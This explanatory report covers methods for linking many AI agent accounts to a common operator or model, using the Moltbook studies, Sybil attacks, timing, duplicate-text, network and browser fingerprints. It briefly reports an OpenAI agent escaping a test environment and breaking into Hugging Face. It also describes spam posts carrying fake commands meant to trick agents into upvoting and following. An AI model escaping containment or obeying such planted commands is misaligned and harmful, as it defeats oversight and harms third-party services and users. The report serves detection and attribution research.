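# Attributing Many AI Agent Accounts to a Common Operator or Model

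## Accounts, agents, models and operators

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents post on social networks, make purchases and rate one another through accounts, which may be usernames, crypto wallets or registered agent names. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that controls it and decides what it is for. One operator can run thousands of accounts and present each as a separate party. Attribution means using behaviour and technical traces to work out which accounts share an operator or a language model. These are separate questions, and the answer to one may be of little help with the other.

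### Counting agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone who copied a key from the site's page code could read its whole database. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's report, found that the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. A simple loop could register millions of agents, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

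The average of 88 agents per owner is not very informative. Gal Nagli, the head of threat exposure at Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register a million users, according to Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*. If the 1.5 million agents include that million, one operator held two thirds of them and the rest averaged about 30 per owner. Linking an agent to a human was also optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), so many agents probably had no entry in the owners table. Each owner entry is only an account with an email address and a handle on X (formerly Twitter). As a count of operators, 17,000 is too high if some people opened several owner accounts and too low if some never claimed their agents, and outsiders can't tell which error is larger.

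Public profiles give a quite different picture of the same site. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 106,916 X handles attached to agents, 99.99% of them to exactly one agent. They concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, but this doesn't follow, because a limit of one agent per handle doesn't limit how many handles a person can have. Some 71% of the handles had neither a profile picture nor a bio, and the median handle had no followers. This is consistent with people who rarely use X, but equally with somebody opening throwaway X accounts in bulk, one per agent.

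Most of the registered agents did little or nothing. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted roughly 185,000 active agents, while Moltbook's homepage at one point showed more than 2.8 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy the site in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Meta Just Purchased Moltbook, a Social Network Run by Bots*, part of the appeal inside Meta was that Moltbook kept agents "tethered to human owners". For most agents, the visible link to an owner was a blank X profile.

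### The Sybil attack

Computer scientists had a name for one party posing as many long before AI agents existed. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) distinguished entities, the actual parties on a network, from identities, the names under which they appear, and defined a Sybil attack as the forging of multiple identities. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, which keep copies of a file on several machines so that no single bad machine can destroy it. That protection is lost if one machine is posing as several.

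Douceur then proved that a network of strangers can't fix this on its own, except under conditions he considered unrealistic. Two parties can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a single computer needs for one. But an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass for ρ participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each and pass for any number of participants. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because enough forged identities can vouch for any number of further ones. A trusted authority that certifies identities does work, and Moltbook's check of X handles was a weak version of one.

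The attack matters wherever people treat the number of participants as evidence. Ten good reviews carry more weight than one because ten reviewers would have to be wrong independently, but if one operator wrote all ten, they represent only one opinion. In a vote, even a small share of operators can gain a large share of the votes. If 990 of 1,000 operators have one account each and the other ten have 88 each, those ten make up 1% of the operators but cast 880 of the 1,870 votes, or 47%.

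Reputation works the same way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of an agent that registers identities A, B and C and uses them to report good dealings with its own identity D. This is already possible under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain and related chains that includes a place to leave feedback. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), one feedback record is enough to fabricate an agent's reputation, at a cost of $0.0027 to $0.055 depending on the chain. More than 98% of the feedback records include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and after suspect reviewers are excluded, between 15.8% and 86.8% of rated agents have no feedback left, depending on the chain (*AgentValve* (2026) collects these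 figures).

One response is to rely on trusted connections instead of the number of accounts. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a seller by the chains of payments that connect it to parties a particular buyer already trusts, so a crowd of fake customers with no such connection adds little. In simulations, an attacker had to spend 20% of what the buyers spent, and manipulation was about 23 times harder than under a standard recommendation rule. But the method needs a payment history, which a forum post or a vote doesn't have. Reid and colleagues also found no deployed reputation system with the identity checks needed to resist Sybil attacks, so for now someone still has to work out which accounts belong together.

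### Six claims about two accounts

"These two accounts are the same" can mean several things, and three more terms help distinguish them. The underlying model is the language model that chooses an agent's words and actions. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies tools, runs commands and manages the loop. The configuration is whatever the operator sets, including instructions, personality files, schedule, tools and memory. The claims below are ordered so that each usually takes more evidence than the one before. Each comes with a case in which it is true but the next one is false.

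1. Both accounts are automated. Many Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, as described in Techzine's *Meta acquires Moltbook social network for AI agents*. One account may run on Claude and the other on Gemini.
2. Both run on the same model. One Claude agent works through OpenClaw, the other through Claude Code, which is Anthropic's own harness.
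3. Both use the same model and the same harness. Two people run Claude through OpenClaw but write different versions of SOUL.md, the file that sets an agent's tone, interests and boundaries, as Li (2026) explains in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Such files largely decide what an agent professes to believe and which topics it takes up, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).
4. Both have the same configuration. Two strangers install Moltbook's standard add-on for OpenClaw and change nothing. Their agents then fetch the same checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and work through it, as Zerhoudi and colleagues document. The agents have the same habits and no operator in common.
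5. Both have the same operator. Li concluded that a single person controlled four accounts that had written 32% of the comments in the sample, typically 12 seconds apart when they landed on the same post. Li did not identify that person.
6. Both belong to a particular, named operator. Nagli's million registrations are an example, and the reason anybody can name him is that he told a reporter.

Even the first claim needs evidence. Wiz showed that a person could post as an "agent" with one hand-written request, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) concedes that outsiders cannot tell a fully autonomous Moltbook agent from one that a human directs or operates. The fifth claim can also be uncertain. The timing of Li's four accounts suggested one controller, but their comments were more varied than ordinary comments, which Li noted as evidence against a single operator.

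Two accounts may share an operator without sharing a model, because an operator can put Claude behind one account and Gemini behind another. A test that shows two accounts use different models therefore doesn't rule out a common operator. Model identification means naming the underlying model, or its family, from observed behaviour. Linking means judging that two accounts share an operator, and it doesn't require knowing who the operator is. A false link is a judgement that two accounts share an operator when they don't. Both tasks usually rely on a fingerprint, a repeatable pattern of behaviour by which an observer can recognise a model, a harness or an operator.

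### Who can see what

How far up the ladder anyone gets depends a lot on where they stand.

The platform that hosts the accounts sees everything they do there, plus their account records. Moltbook's leaked tables held each agent's login key, owners' email addresses and X handles, and private messages between agents. A platform can also log the network address behind each request, but it cannot see which model wrote a post. Academic researchers mostly have less information because they work from what the platform makes public. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) notes that outside observers cannot see the instructions behind each Moltbook agent.

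A website or service that an agent visits sees only the agent's requests, where they came from, their order and timing, and any account the agent used there. Even when an agent does real damage, this evidence may not show whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) points out that such evidence identifies neither the company serving the model nor the customer account that paid for it.

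A gateway is a service through which many agents send their traffic. Some gateways sit between agents and models. OpenRouter, for instance, lets customers reach many models through one service. The company running such a gateway can see one customer's prompts and replies across several models, so it is best placed to notice an operator who switches models between accounts. It does not see what the agents then do elsewhere. The company providing the model may see only the gateway as its customer.

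Finally, Chocron and colleagues assume that the company serving the model records the input, output, time, session number and customer account for each call. These records are nearly ideal for linking, but the company doesn't see the agent's outside actions, so it can't easily tell which of its many sessions produced a given post or break-in. If an operator runs an open model on private machines, no such company is there to keep records.

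In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began reconstructing what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its test. Although OpenAI was not hiding, the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected, according to Chocron and colleagues, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to tell whose agent it was.

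### Methods and how to score them

Passive methods rely only on observing an agent's behaviour. Li's measurement of the gaps between comments is passive and works on old data. Active methods involve questioning an agent or setting up a situation, then studying the response. For example, Chocron and colleagues place a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference number, where the agent will read it, then ask the model company to search its logs for that string. Active methods can reveal things that ordinary behaviour never does, but they require access to the agent while it is running, and the operator may notice.

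Attribution tests also differ in the answers they allow. A closed-set test assumes that the right answer is on a known list. Given ten candidate models, it picks the best match among them even when the account runs on an eleventh. An open-set test can also return "none of these". Open-set tests are harder and usually score worse, but identifying operators usually requires one because nobody has a list of everyone who might be running agents.

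Most linking methods give each pair of accounts a score, higher meaning more likely to share an operator, and then flag the pairs above some cutoff. Suppose there are five pairs and the truth is known:

| Pair | Score | Same operator? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.7 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.4 | no |
| E | 0.2 | no |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the method flags pairs A, B and C. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are correct, which is two out of three here because B is a false link. Recall is the share of true pairs that the method flags, which is two out of two. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 leaves only A, so precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. Which cutoff is better depends on what happens to flagged accounts. If they are banned, a false link causes an unjust ban, but if a person checks them first, it takes that person a few minutes.

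AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random true pair scores above a random false one, so it doesn't require a cutoff. Two true pairs and three false pairs give six comparisons, and the true pair scores higher in all but one, C against B. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not account for how rare true pairs are, and on a large platform they are so rare that a method with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false links.

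All of these measures require known correct answers, which are rarely available on live platforms. Li had no accounts whose degree of human control was known for certain, and used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook as a substitute test. Treating X handles as the correct answers would give misleading scores. If one operator had a thousand agents behind a thousand blank handles, a method that correctly linked them all would have a precision of zero.

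## Synchronized activity, duplicated posts and the Moltbook studies

When one program runs many accounts, they tend to become active at the same time, comment on the same posts and publish the same text. Researchers have looked for these patterns among fake Facebook and Twitter accounts for more than a decade, and soon after Moltbook's launch several teams applied similar measurements to AI agents. One team found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents, and another found them in 66.1%. The figures differ mainly because the teams counted different things as signs of coordination.

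### Methods built for human accounts

CopyCatch, an early system, looked for groups of Facebook users who liked the same pages at about the same time. It could catch only things an account does once, such as liking a page. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described SynchroTrap, a more general system that looks for loosely synchronized activity. It compares accounts' actions, adds up the matches over a longer period such as a week, and clusters the accounts that keep matching. According to *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), more than 99% of SynchroTrap's detections were correct, and in one month of use it uncovered 1,156 large campaigns and more than two million malicious accounts.

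Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, turned the idea into a method that works for almost any kind of behaviour. The investigator guesses what the operator is doing and picks a trace that would reveal it, such as shared images, links or posting times. The investigator then links each account to its traces, connects accounts whose traces are similar, and drops the weak connections. The clusters that remain are treated as suspects and inspected by hand. In a study of tweets about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they matched accounts by the images they posted and left out any account with fewer than five images, because a match on one or two means little. They also suggest giving less weight to popular items, since many unconnected people may, for example, mention the same celebrity.

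These methods rely heavily on short time limits and repetition. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains that strangers often share the same link but rarely do so repeatedly within a short time of each other. To study a propaganda campaign against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance. Requiring two matches at once, such as tweets that share both a hashtag and a link, also reduces accidental matches, as in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021).

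All of this depends on the assumption, stated by Pacheco and colleagues, that real users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. That is reasonable for people, but agents with unrelated owners may use the same model, run on the same schedule and follow the same checklist. They are therefore much less independent to begin with, and a match that would be strong evidence of coordination between two people can be ordinary between two agents.

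Accounts can also be coordinated without having a common operator. For example, the members of a fan club might agree to post at noon, each from their own account.

### Scoring how often two accounts are active together

The Jaccard similarity of two accounts measures how much their posting times overlap. With time divided into equal windows, it is the number of windows in which both accounts posted, divided by the number in which at least one did. A score of 1 means that they always posted in the same windows, and 0 means that they never did. Windows in which neither posted don't count. Most accounts are silent most of the time, so counting shared silence would make them all look alike.

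Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, applied this score to nine days of Moltbook posts, using ten-minute windows. The highest-scoring pair was VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness. At least one of them was active in 64 windows, and both were active in 61, so their score is 61/64, or 0.953.

To estimate how much of this overlap could be chance, suppose one account was active in 63 of the 1,296 ten-minute windows in nine days and the other in 62, which fits the reported numbers. If both had picked their windows at random, the expected overlap would be 63 × 62 / 1,296, or about three windows, and the Jaccard score would be about 0.02.

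Assuming random timing understates how much two unrelated accounts would overlap, though, because Moltbook's activity peaked during North American and European business hours. Zhang and colleagues attribute this peak to the time zones of the people running the agents. If both accounts were active only during the same eight hours of each day, the expected overlap would rise to nine windows and the score to about 0.08, still far below 0.953.

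A shared schedule is a more serious alternative. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook's standard instructions told agents to check the site every four hours until 5 February 2026, when the interval became 30 minutes. Four hours contain 24 ten-minute slots, so two strangers' agents on the default settings have a 1 in 24 chance of checking in during the same slot. A 30-minute interval has only three slots, so the chance is 1 in 3. If two agents share a slot, their clocks don't drift and both post at every check-in, they could match every time and get a perfect score.

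In practice that seems to have been rare, at least during those nine days. The 27,270 agents in the data form about 372 million pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found only 160 with a score above 0.5. Many agents posted too little to match anyone repeatedly, and agents don't have to post each time they wake. The top pair is therefore unusual, and coincidence is a poor explanation for it. The two agents could have had the same operator, or two operators working together, or they could have happened to share an unusual schedule or trigger. Zhang and colleagues report no test that would distinguish these explanations.

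One useful test would be to shift one account's record forward by exactly four hours and recompute the overlap score. The score would stay mostly the same if the overlap came from a common four-hour schedule, but it would drop sharply if the overlap came from a single script running at irregular times. A sharp drop could also mean that two separate agents reacted to the same events, so the next step would be to compare the pair with other agents that reacted to those events.

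Small windows produce fewer accidental matches, but they also split real ones. With ten-minute windows, posts at 10:09 and 10:11 don't match, while posts at 10:00 and 10:09 do. The Jaccard score is also unreliable for quiet accounts, because two agents that each posted once, in the same window, get a perfect score of 1.

### What regular posting can reveal

A different timing measure looks at one account alone. The coefficient of variation (CoV) is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. Here are two invented agents that each made six posts in 20 hours:

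| Agent | Gaps between posts (hours) | Average gap | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 19.5 | 4.0 | 7.75 | 1.94 |

Agent A appears to post automatically on a timer. Agent B posted in a quick burst, stopped for most of a day, and then resumed.

Li used this measure to separate agents that ran on their own from agents that people were prompting, reasoning that human prompts would disrupt the regular posting rhythm set by an agent's scheduled check-ins. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced.

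These cutoffs are questionable. If an agent posts at random, with the same small chance of posting at every moment, the standard deviation of its gaps equals their average, so its CoV is 1. Li's boundary for human influence is also 1, so in a short record a random poster could easily fall on either side of it.

A scheduled agent can also look irregular because it sometimes has nothing to post. If it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is the square root of 1 − p. An agent that posts at one check-in out of four scores 0.87, which Li would class as mixed, even though no human intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins. Five posts also give only four gaps, which can't produce a CoV above 2 however uneven they are, so the least active agents could never enter Li's most irregular class.

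Zerhoudi and colleagues measured the same thing and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They took the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their data, counted comments as well as posts, and found that 99 were irregular. But these agents were obviously automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which raises the CoV just as bursts of human activity would. Zerhoudi and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the agents act at random moments, but they had pooled the gaps of all 100 agents. The sub-second gaps are better evidence of automation, because a mixture of fast and slow random posters would also fail that test.

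Li's main check on the method was Moltbook's shutdown in early February, but the paper gives incompatible accounts of which agents returned first. In one, it was the human-operated agents. 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. In the other, automated agents returned first because they "required no manual reconfiguration", which raised the share of regular agents to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The two figures could both be correct, since they cover different periods, but the explanations can't both be, because Li also writes that the restart cancelled every agent's login token, so somebody had to reconnect each one by hand.

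Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. Li describes a 44-hour outage, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. *When Agents Talk* lists more than 500 spam posts on the evening of 31 January, after the time Li gives for Moltbook going offline. An outage that started one day later would fit both the 44-hour duration and the spam posts.

This test measures the regularity of a single account, so even a perfect version would not link accounts to each other. Thousands of agents with unrelated operators may all have a CoV of 0.1, and a single operator may run one agent on a timer while prompting another by hand.

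### Four accounts and a 12-second gap

Li's evidence for a common operator comes from a separate analysis of comments. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the total. Zhang and colleagues found that the same four accounts were also the most prolific in a different archive, with 28% of all comments, so the concentration is not an accident of Li's sample.

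The 12-second gap is the median over 877 posts on which at least two of the four accounts had commented. Half of the gaps were between 4 and 47 seconds, and about three quarters were under a minute. Li infers that one script worked through a list of posts, commenting from each account in turn.

The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because many Moltbook accounts commented quickly. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the median time to a first comment was 16 seconds. Two unrelated bots that both watch for new posts would also comment within seconds of each other. However, Li reports that the four accounts commented an average of about 12 minutes after a post went up. If each account had an independent random delay averaging 12 minutes, the typical gap between two of them would be about eight minutes, and only 8% of gaps would be under one minute. The observed gaps would then be very hard to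 explain without a common script. But many instant comments and a few very late ones can also produce an average of 12 minutes, so the median delay would be more informative.

Of the 118,455 comments with readable timestamps, 118,199 (99.8%) were posted on 5 February. Four accounts that surge on the same day probably have something in common, but that day was unusual for the whole site. The standard check-in interval dropped from four hours to 30 minutes, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily comments peaked at 2.2 million at about that time. Another account, ClaudeOpenBot, which Li does not count as part of the group, wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours that day.

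After 5 February the four accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5%, which Li links to action by the platform. A change in Li's data collection may explain some of the fall. Li collected every comment up to that date, but afterwards mainly those in busy threads. The four accounts had concentrated on new posts with few upvotes, so the later sample could have missed some of their comments.

The strongest evidence against a single operator is the variety of the comments. Li represented the meaning of each comment as a list of numbers and used these to score how similar pairs of comments were. Two comments by the same ordinary account scored 0.258 on average, while the four heavy commenters averaged only 0.157. One would expect a crude spam script to score higher than ordinary accounts. Li suggests that either several operators were involved or one operator deliberately varied the text.

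Another of Li's results may point the other way. Comments from two different accounts in the group had a similarity score of 0.160, almost the same as two comments from one account. This could happen if a single program were writing for all four accounts, or if all four wrote about a wide range of topics. A comparison with pairs of unrelated accounts would help to decide between these explanations, but Li's baseline covers only comments by the same account.

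In Zhang and colleagues' list of the site's highest-scoring posts, three of the top four are by members of this group, which Li doesn't discuss. They are SlimeZone's "Awakening to Autonomy", EnronEnjoyer's "Awakening Code: Breaking Free" and MilkMan's "Path to Autonomy", whose title is in Chinese. Each had more than 585,000 points, while an ordinary post averaged about 51. The other post in the top four, by Cybercassi, had 730,718 points, ten more than SlimeZone's. Three accounts with the same theme and similarly implausible scores are unlikely to be unrelated, and Cybercassi may belong with them or may have used the same source of fake votes. The evidence as a whole makes common control of the four accounts likely. It is much less clear whether one person or a team controlled them.

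### Crowds around the same post

Many coordinated campaigns involve more than two accounts. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, recorded an episode of coordination whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post within ten minutes. In 30 days of data covering 11,874 agents, they found 5,479 such episodes, which involved nearly nine agents on average and lasted about four minutes. Posts with an episode drew about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one, and appeared more than three times as often in the feeds the researchers sampled.

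Part of this result follows from the definition, because the five quick reactions that qualify a post also count towards its engagement. Popularity can produce the rest. Every agent that checks the site sees the post at the top of the feed, and five of them may well respond within ten minutes without anyone arranging it. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that coordination isn't always malicious and that their comparison doesn't establish cause. They use Moltbook's spam flags to identify suspicious bursts, and call the resulting labels weak. Some details also need care. They list an average of 4.15 agents for episodes on comments, which is impossible if every episode has at least five.

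Their data also show that raw counts of shared posts are misleading, because very active accounts often comment on the same posts even without coordinating. The two agents with the most shared posts, Subtext and cybercentry, both commented on 211. But Subtext had written 2,204 comments and cybercentry 1,671, so if neither had commented more than once on the same post, their Jaccard score would be about 0.06.

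One large group of agents in the data apparently has a common operator and a harmless purpose. A single X handle was attached to 2,328 agents, while the next largest had four. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the handle belongs to Moltbook's creator, who made many agents to maintain and test the site. When they removed activity linked to the system, the extra engagement of coordinated posts fell from 506% to 365%, and the extra exposure from 243% to 105%. The ownership record is doubtful, however, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no handles with more than one agent.

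### Copied text and numbered names

Identical text can be much stronger evidence than timing if the text is unusual. On 31 January 2026, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman posted 7,179 spam messages in two campaigns, which *When Agents Talk* reconstructs minute by minute. The first campaign promoted "Karma for Karma" with the slogan "No more humans". After a single test post in the early morning, thehackerman posted 199 copies in one minute, and 17 minutes later Hackerclaw posted 4,999 in one minute. Within half an hour, the same two accounts began the second campaign with a different message, containing fake commands meant to trick agents into upvoting and following.

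A single operator probably ran both accounts, and *When Agents Talk* reaches the same conclusion. A copycat could have picked up the public slogan in 17 minutes, but would also have had to join the second campaign under a name that already resembled the first account's.

Ordinary duplicates are much weaker evidence of a common operator on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of all comments in their data were exact copies of some template. Agents run by different people also tend to write alike because they read the same instructions. Moltbook's standard file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today", and Li found that about 17% of posts and comments before the shutdown used phrases such as "my human".

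The largest set of identical posts that Zhang and colleagues found was a short command for minting, or creating, units of a crypto token called CLAW. It appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, about 18 posts per name, and they call it the largest coordinated operation on the site. They may be right, but the text alone doesn't show coordination, because anyone who wants the token has to post the same machine-readable command. An agent could copy it from any other agent's post. Minting also spread far beyond 136 accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated minting commands made up 64.1% of the posts in m/general, Moltbook's largest forum, over 40 days, or more than half a million posts. The weighting that Pacheco and colleagues recommend would give such a common message almost no weight. The wallets that received the tokens would be better evidence.

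Account names can also point to a common source. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts named coalition_node_ followed by a number between 001 and 200. Such a series doesn't arise by accident. A stranger could have registered a few of the missing numbers, but most of these accounts almost certainly came from one source. The study also found 300 other groups of numbered names, but only 15 groups in all had ten or more members. Small groups are weak evidence because people often add a number when the name they want is taken.

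The result depends heavily on the matching rule. Li removed numbers and common endings such as "bot", "ai" and "agent" from account names, then grouped accounts when three or more had the same remaining name. This put 6,823 of 22,020 agents, or 31%, into groups. One of the largest consisted of 125 variations on "Gpt", a name many people might think of for an AI agent.

### Why one study flagged 13.7% and another 66.1%

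Zhang and colleagues used four signals: duplicate posts or comments, overlapping activity, numbered names, and agents replying to their own posts. They flagged the 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%) that showed at least one signal, and describe them as consistent with clusters run by the same owner. But an agent replying to itself isn't evidence of a second account. 1,183 agents did this, so up to a third of those flagged may have shown no other signal. Only 20 agents showed three or more signals.

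The higher figure comes from Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*. They wanted to know whether fake accounts were distorting their picture of Moltbook's social structure, so they tried to remove them. Of 174,458 agents, they flagged 115,232, or 66.1%, as "puppets" because they met at least one of these four rules:

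| Signal | Rule | Agents flagged | Does it require a second account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More than 847 posts in three months | 410 | No |
| Bursts | At least three posts in a row, less than a second apart | 98,504 | No |
| Duplication | Very similar posts, from one agent or a cluster of agents | 80,960 | Not always |
| Synchrony | More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 | Yes |

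Almost the entire total comes from bursts and duplication, and an agent can do either alone. An agent that posts three times within two seconds is certainly automated, but it doesn't need a partner to do this, and an agent can also duplicate its own posts. The only rule that always requires several accounts to act together flagged 27 agents, which form at most two groups because each group needs more than ten members.

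Requiring two signals instead of one lowers the total to 64,605 agents, or 37.0%, but doesn't fix the problem. Volume and synchrony together flagged no more than 437 agents, so nearly all the agents in the stricter group qualified by posting quickly and repetitively. Requiring three signals leaves only 32 agents.

Lu and colleagues inspected 200 of the flagged accounts by hand and judged that 94% had been flagged correctly. They acknowledge that no set of known answers exists for Moltbook, so the reviewers were judging how the accounts looked, not checking who ran them. An account that posts several times a second looks like a bot, but every account on Moltbook is supposed to be an AI agent, so looking like a bot doesn't identify an account's operator.

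The two studies also cover different periods, nine days and about three months, and a longer period gives each agent more chances to trigger a rule. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many agents share an operator. The true figure could be lower than both, because a single account can trigger many of the flags, or higher than both, because accounts that rarely post provide almost nothing to compare. In Li's data, 82% of the agents that posted or commented had made fewer than five posts. A timing test could hardly detect an operator with a thousand accounts that each posted once, unless the posts came out together or had the same text.

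## Network addresses, browsers and wallets that accounts share

Each time an account connects to a platform, it leaves an internet address and details of the software that made the connection, even if it posts only once. If the agent uses a browser, the visit can also reveal details of the machine. Accounts on a blockchain leave a public record of payments.

In 2026 three research teams tested whether web traces could identify which AI agent product, such as ChatGPT Agent or Claude for Chrome, was visiting a website. None tried to tell one operator from another.

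### Addresses and encrypted handshakes

A website sees the IP address behind each request and can look up which network it belongs to, such as a home internet provider or a data centre. Two accounts that keep using one address may be run from the same home, office or server, but they may also belong to unrelated people. Giotsas and Fayed point out in *One IP address, many users* that a single address of the older IPv4 type can now represent hundreds or even thousands of users, because internet providers, VPNs and proxies put many customers behind it. Traffic patterns can reveal that some addresses are shared. For example, *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) shows that one address belonging to a proxy service for businesses had little traffic at weekends.

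Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, ran six web agents and older scraping and automation tools on test sites and recorded 1,383 visits. A classifier that used only the address and network identified the right tool 59.6% of the time. It did worst on the tools that ran on the researchers' own machines, because they all used the same connections. Those shared addresses are still useful for linking, because they pointed to the tools' common operator, the research team.

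Another trace is the TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection. The visitor's software first lists the encryption methods and options it supports, and a tool called JA4 condenses this list into a short code. A match suggests the same browser or networking library, so everybody with a similar version of Chrome may match too. Fayolle and colleagues found only 21 different codes in their data. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome shared their codes with people using ordinary Chrome, and the handshake alone identified the right tool 45.4% of the time.

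Different codes don't rule out a common source either, because one browser can produce several codes depending on whether it is resuming an earlier session and which transport protocol it uses.

The handshake sometimes contains information about the machine. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, which fell into two groups by the encryption method they listed first. Chrome's underlying code changes this order depending on whether the computer has hardware support for a common encryption standard, so the groups probably reflect the hardware the agents ran on. Because the order only divides computers into two groups, it is weak evidence for linking any two accounts.

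### Headers, browser properties and cookies

Every web request carries headers, which are short lines naming the browser, the preferred languages and the purpose of the request. Automation software often gets them slightly wrong. In 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source web agent, Kang and colleagues found combinations of headers that no real browser would send. In 93% of those from AutoGen, another open-source system, two headers identified the browser differently. These mistakes come from the software, so they would probably also appear in requests from other people running the same version.

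Kang and colleagues also treat the order of the headers as a sign of AI. Almost every page request had a new order (199 different orders in 200 requests from AutoGen), and they suggest that the agents rearrange headers as part of their reasoning. This is doubtful, because the browser normally assembles the headers without the language model. A more likely cause is the test server, which was written in Go, a programming language whose standard web library doesn't preserve header order. Counting the header orders in the human visitors' requests would help settle the question.

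A script on a web page can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and much else, which together often form a distinctive combination. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and another team recorded the same values. Two accounts with this combination very probably both use ChatGPT Agent, but they may not share an operator, because its other customers would have the same combination.

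Cookies can link accounts much more strongly. A site can store a random label in a visitor's browser and read it back on the next visit. If the same label appears under a second account, both accounts have almost certainly used the same browser profile. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw keep cookies between sessions, and that Claude for Chrome can use those already in its user's browser. Browser Use and Crawl4AI start each session without saved cookies by default, so the absence of a shared cookie is only weak evidence that two accounts have different operators.

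### Typing, scrolling and the FP-Agent study

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared browser properties with behaviour on the page. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers trained one classifier on 418 browser features, another on 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse use, and a third on both sets.

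On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, the browser classifier scored about 0.80 and the behaviour classifier scored 0.999. The browser classifier did poorly mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser properties on the same Mac. That fingerprint appeared most often with Atlas in the training data, so the classifier labelled the other two as Atlas.

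This failure would also help with linking, since the fingerprint described the computer and all three agents were running on it. But other computers of the same model may have the same fingerprint. Among the students, a single fingerprint covered 12.5% of the data, equivalent to seven of the 56 people.

Behaviour worked well because each product has its own way of operating a page:

- ChatGPT Agent pastes text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser claims to be running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.
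- Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types the rest about 10 milliseconds apart.
- Claude for Chrome fills in a field without any keystrokes, but switches to typing if the prompt tells it to.

None of the agents moved the mouse pointer continuously between clicks, as the students did. The pointer simply jumped to the next target.

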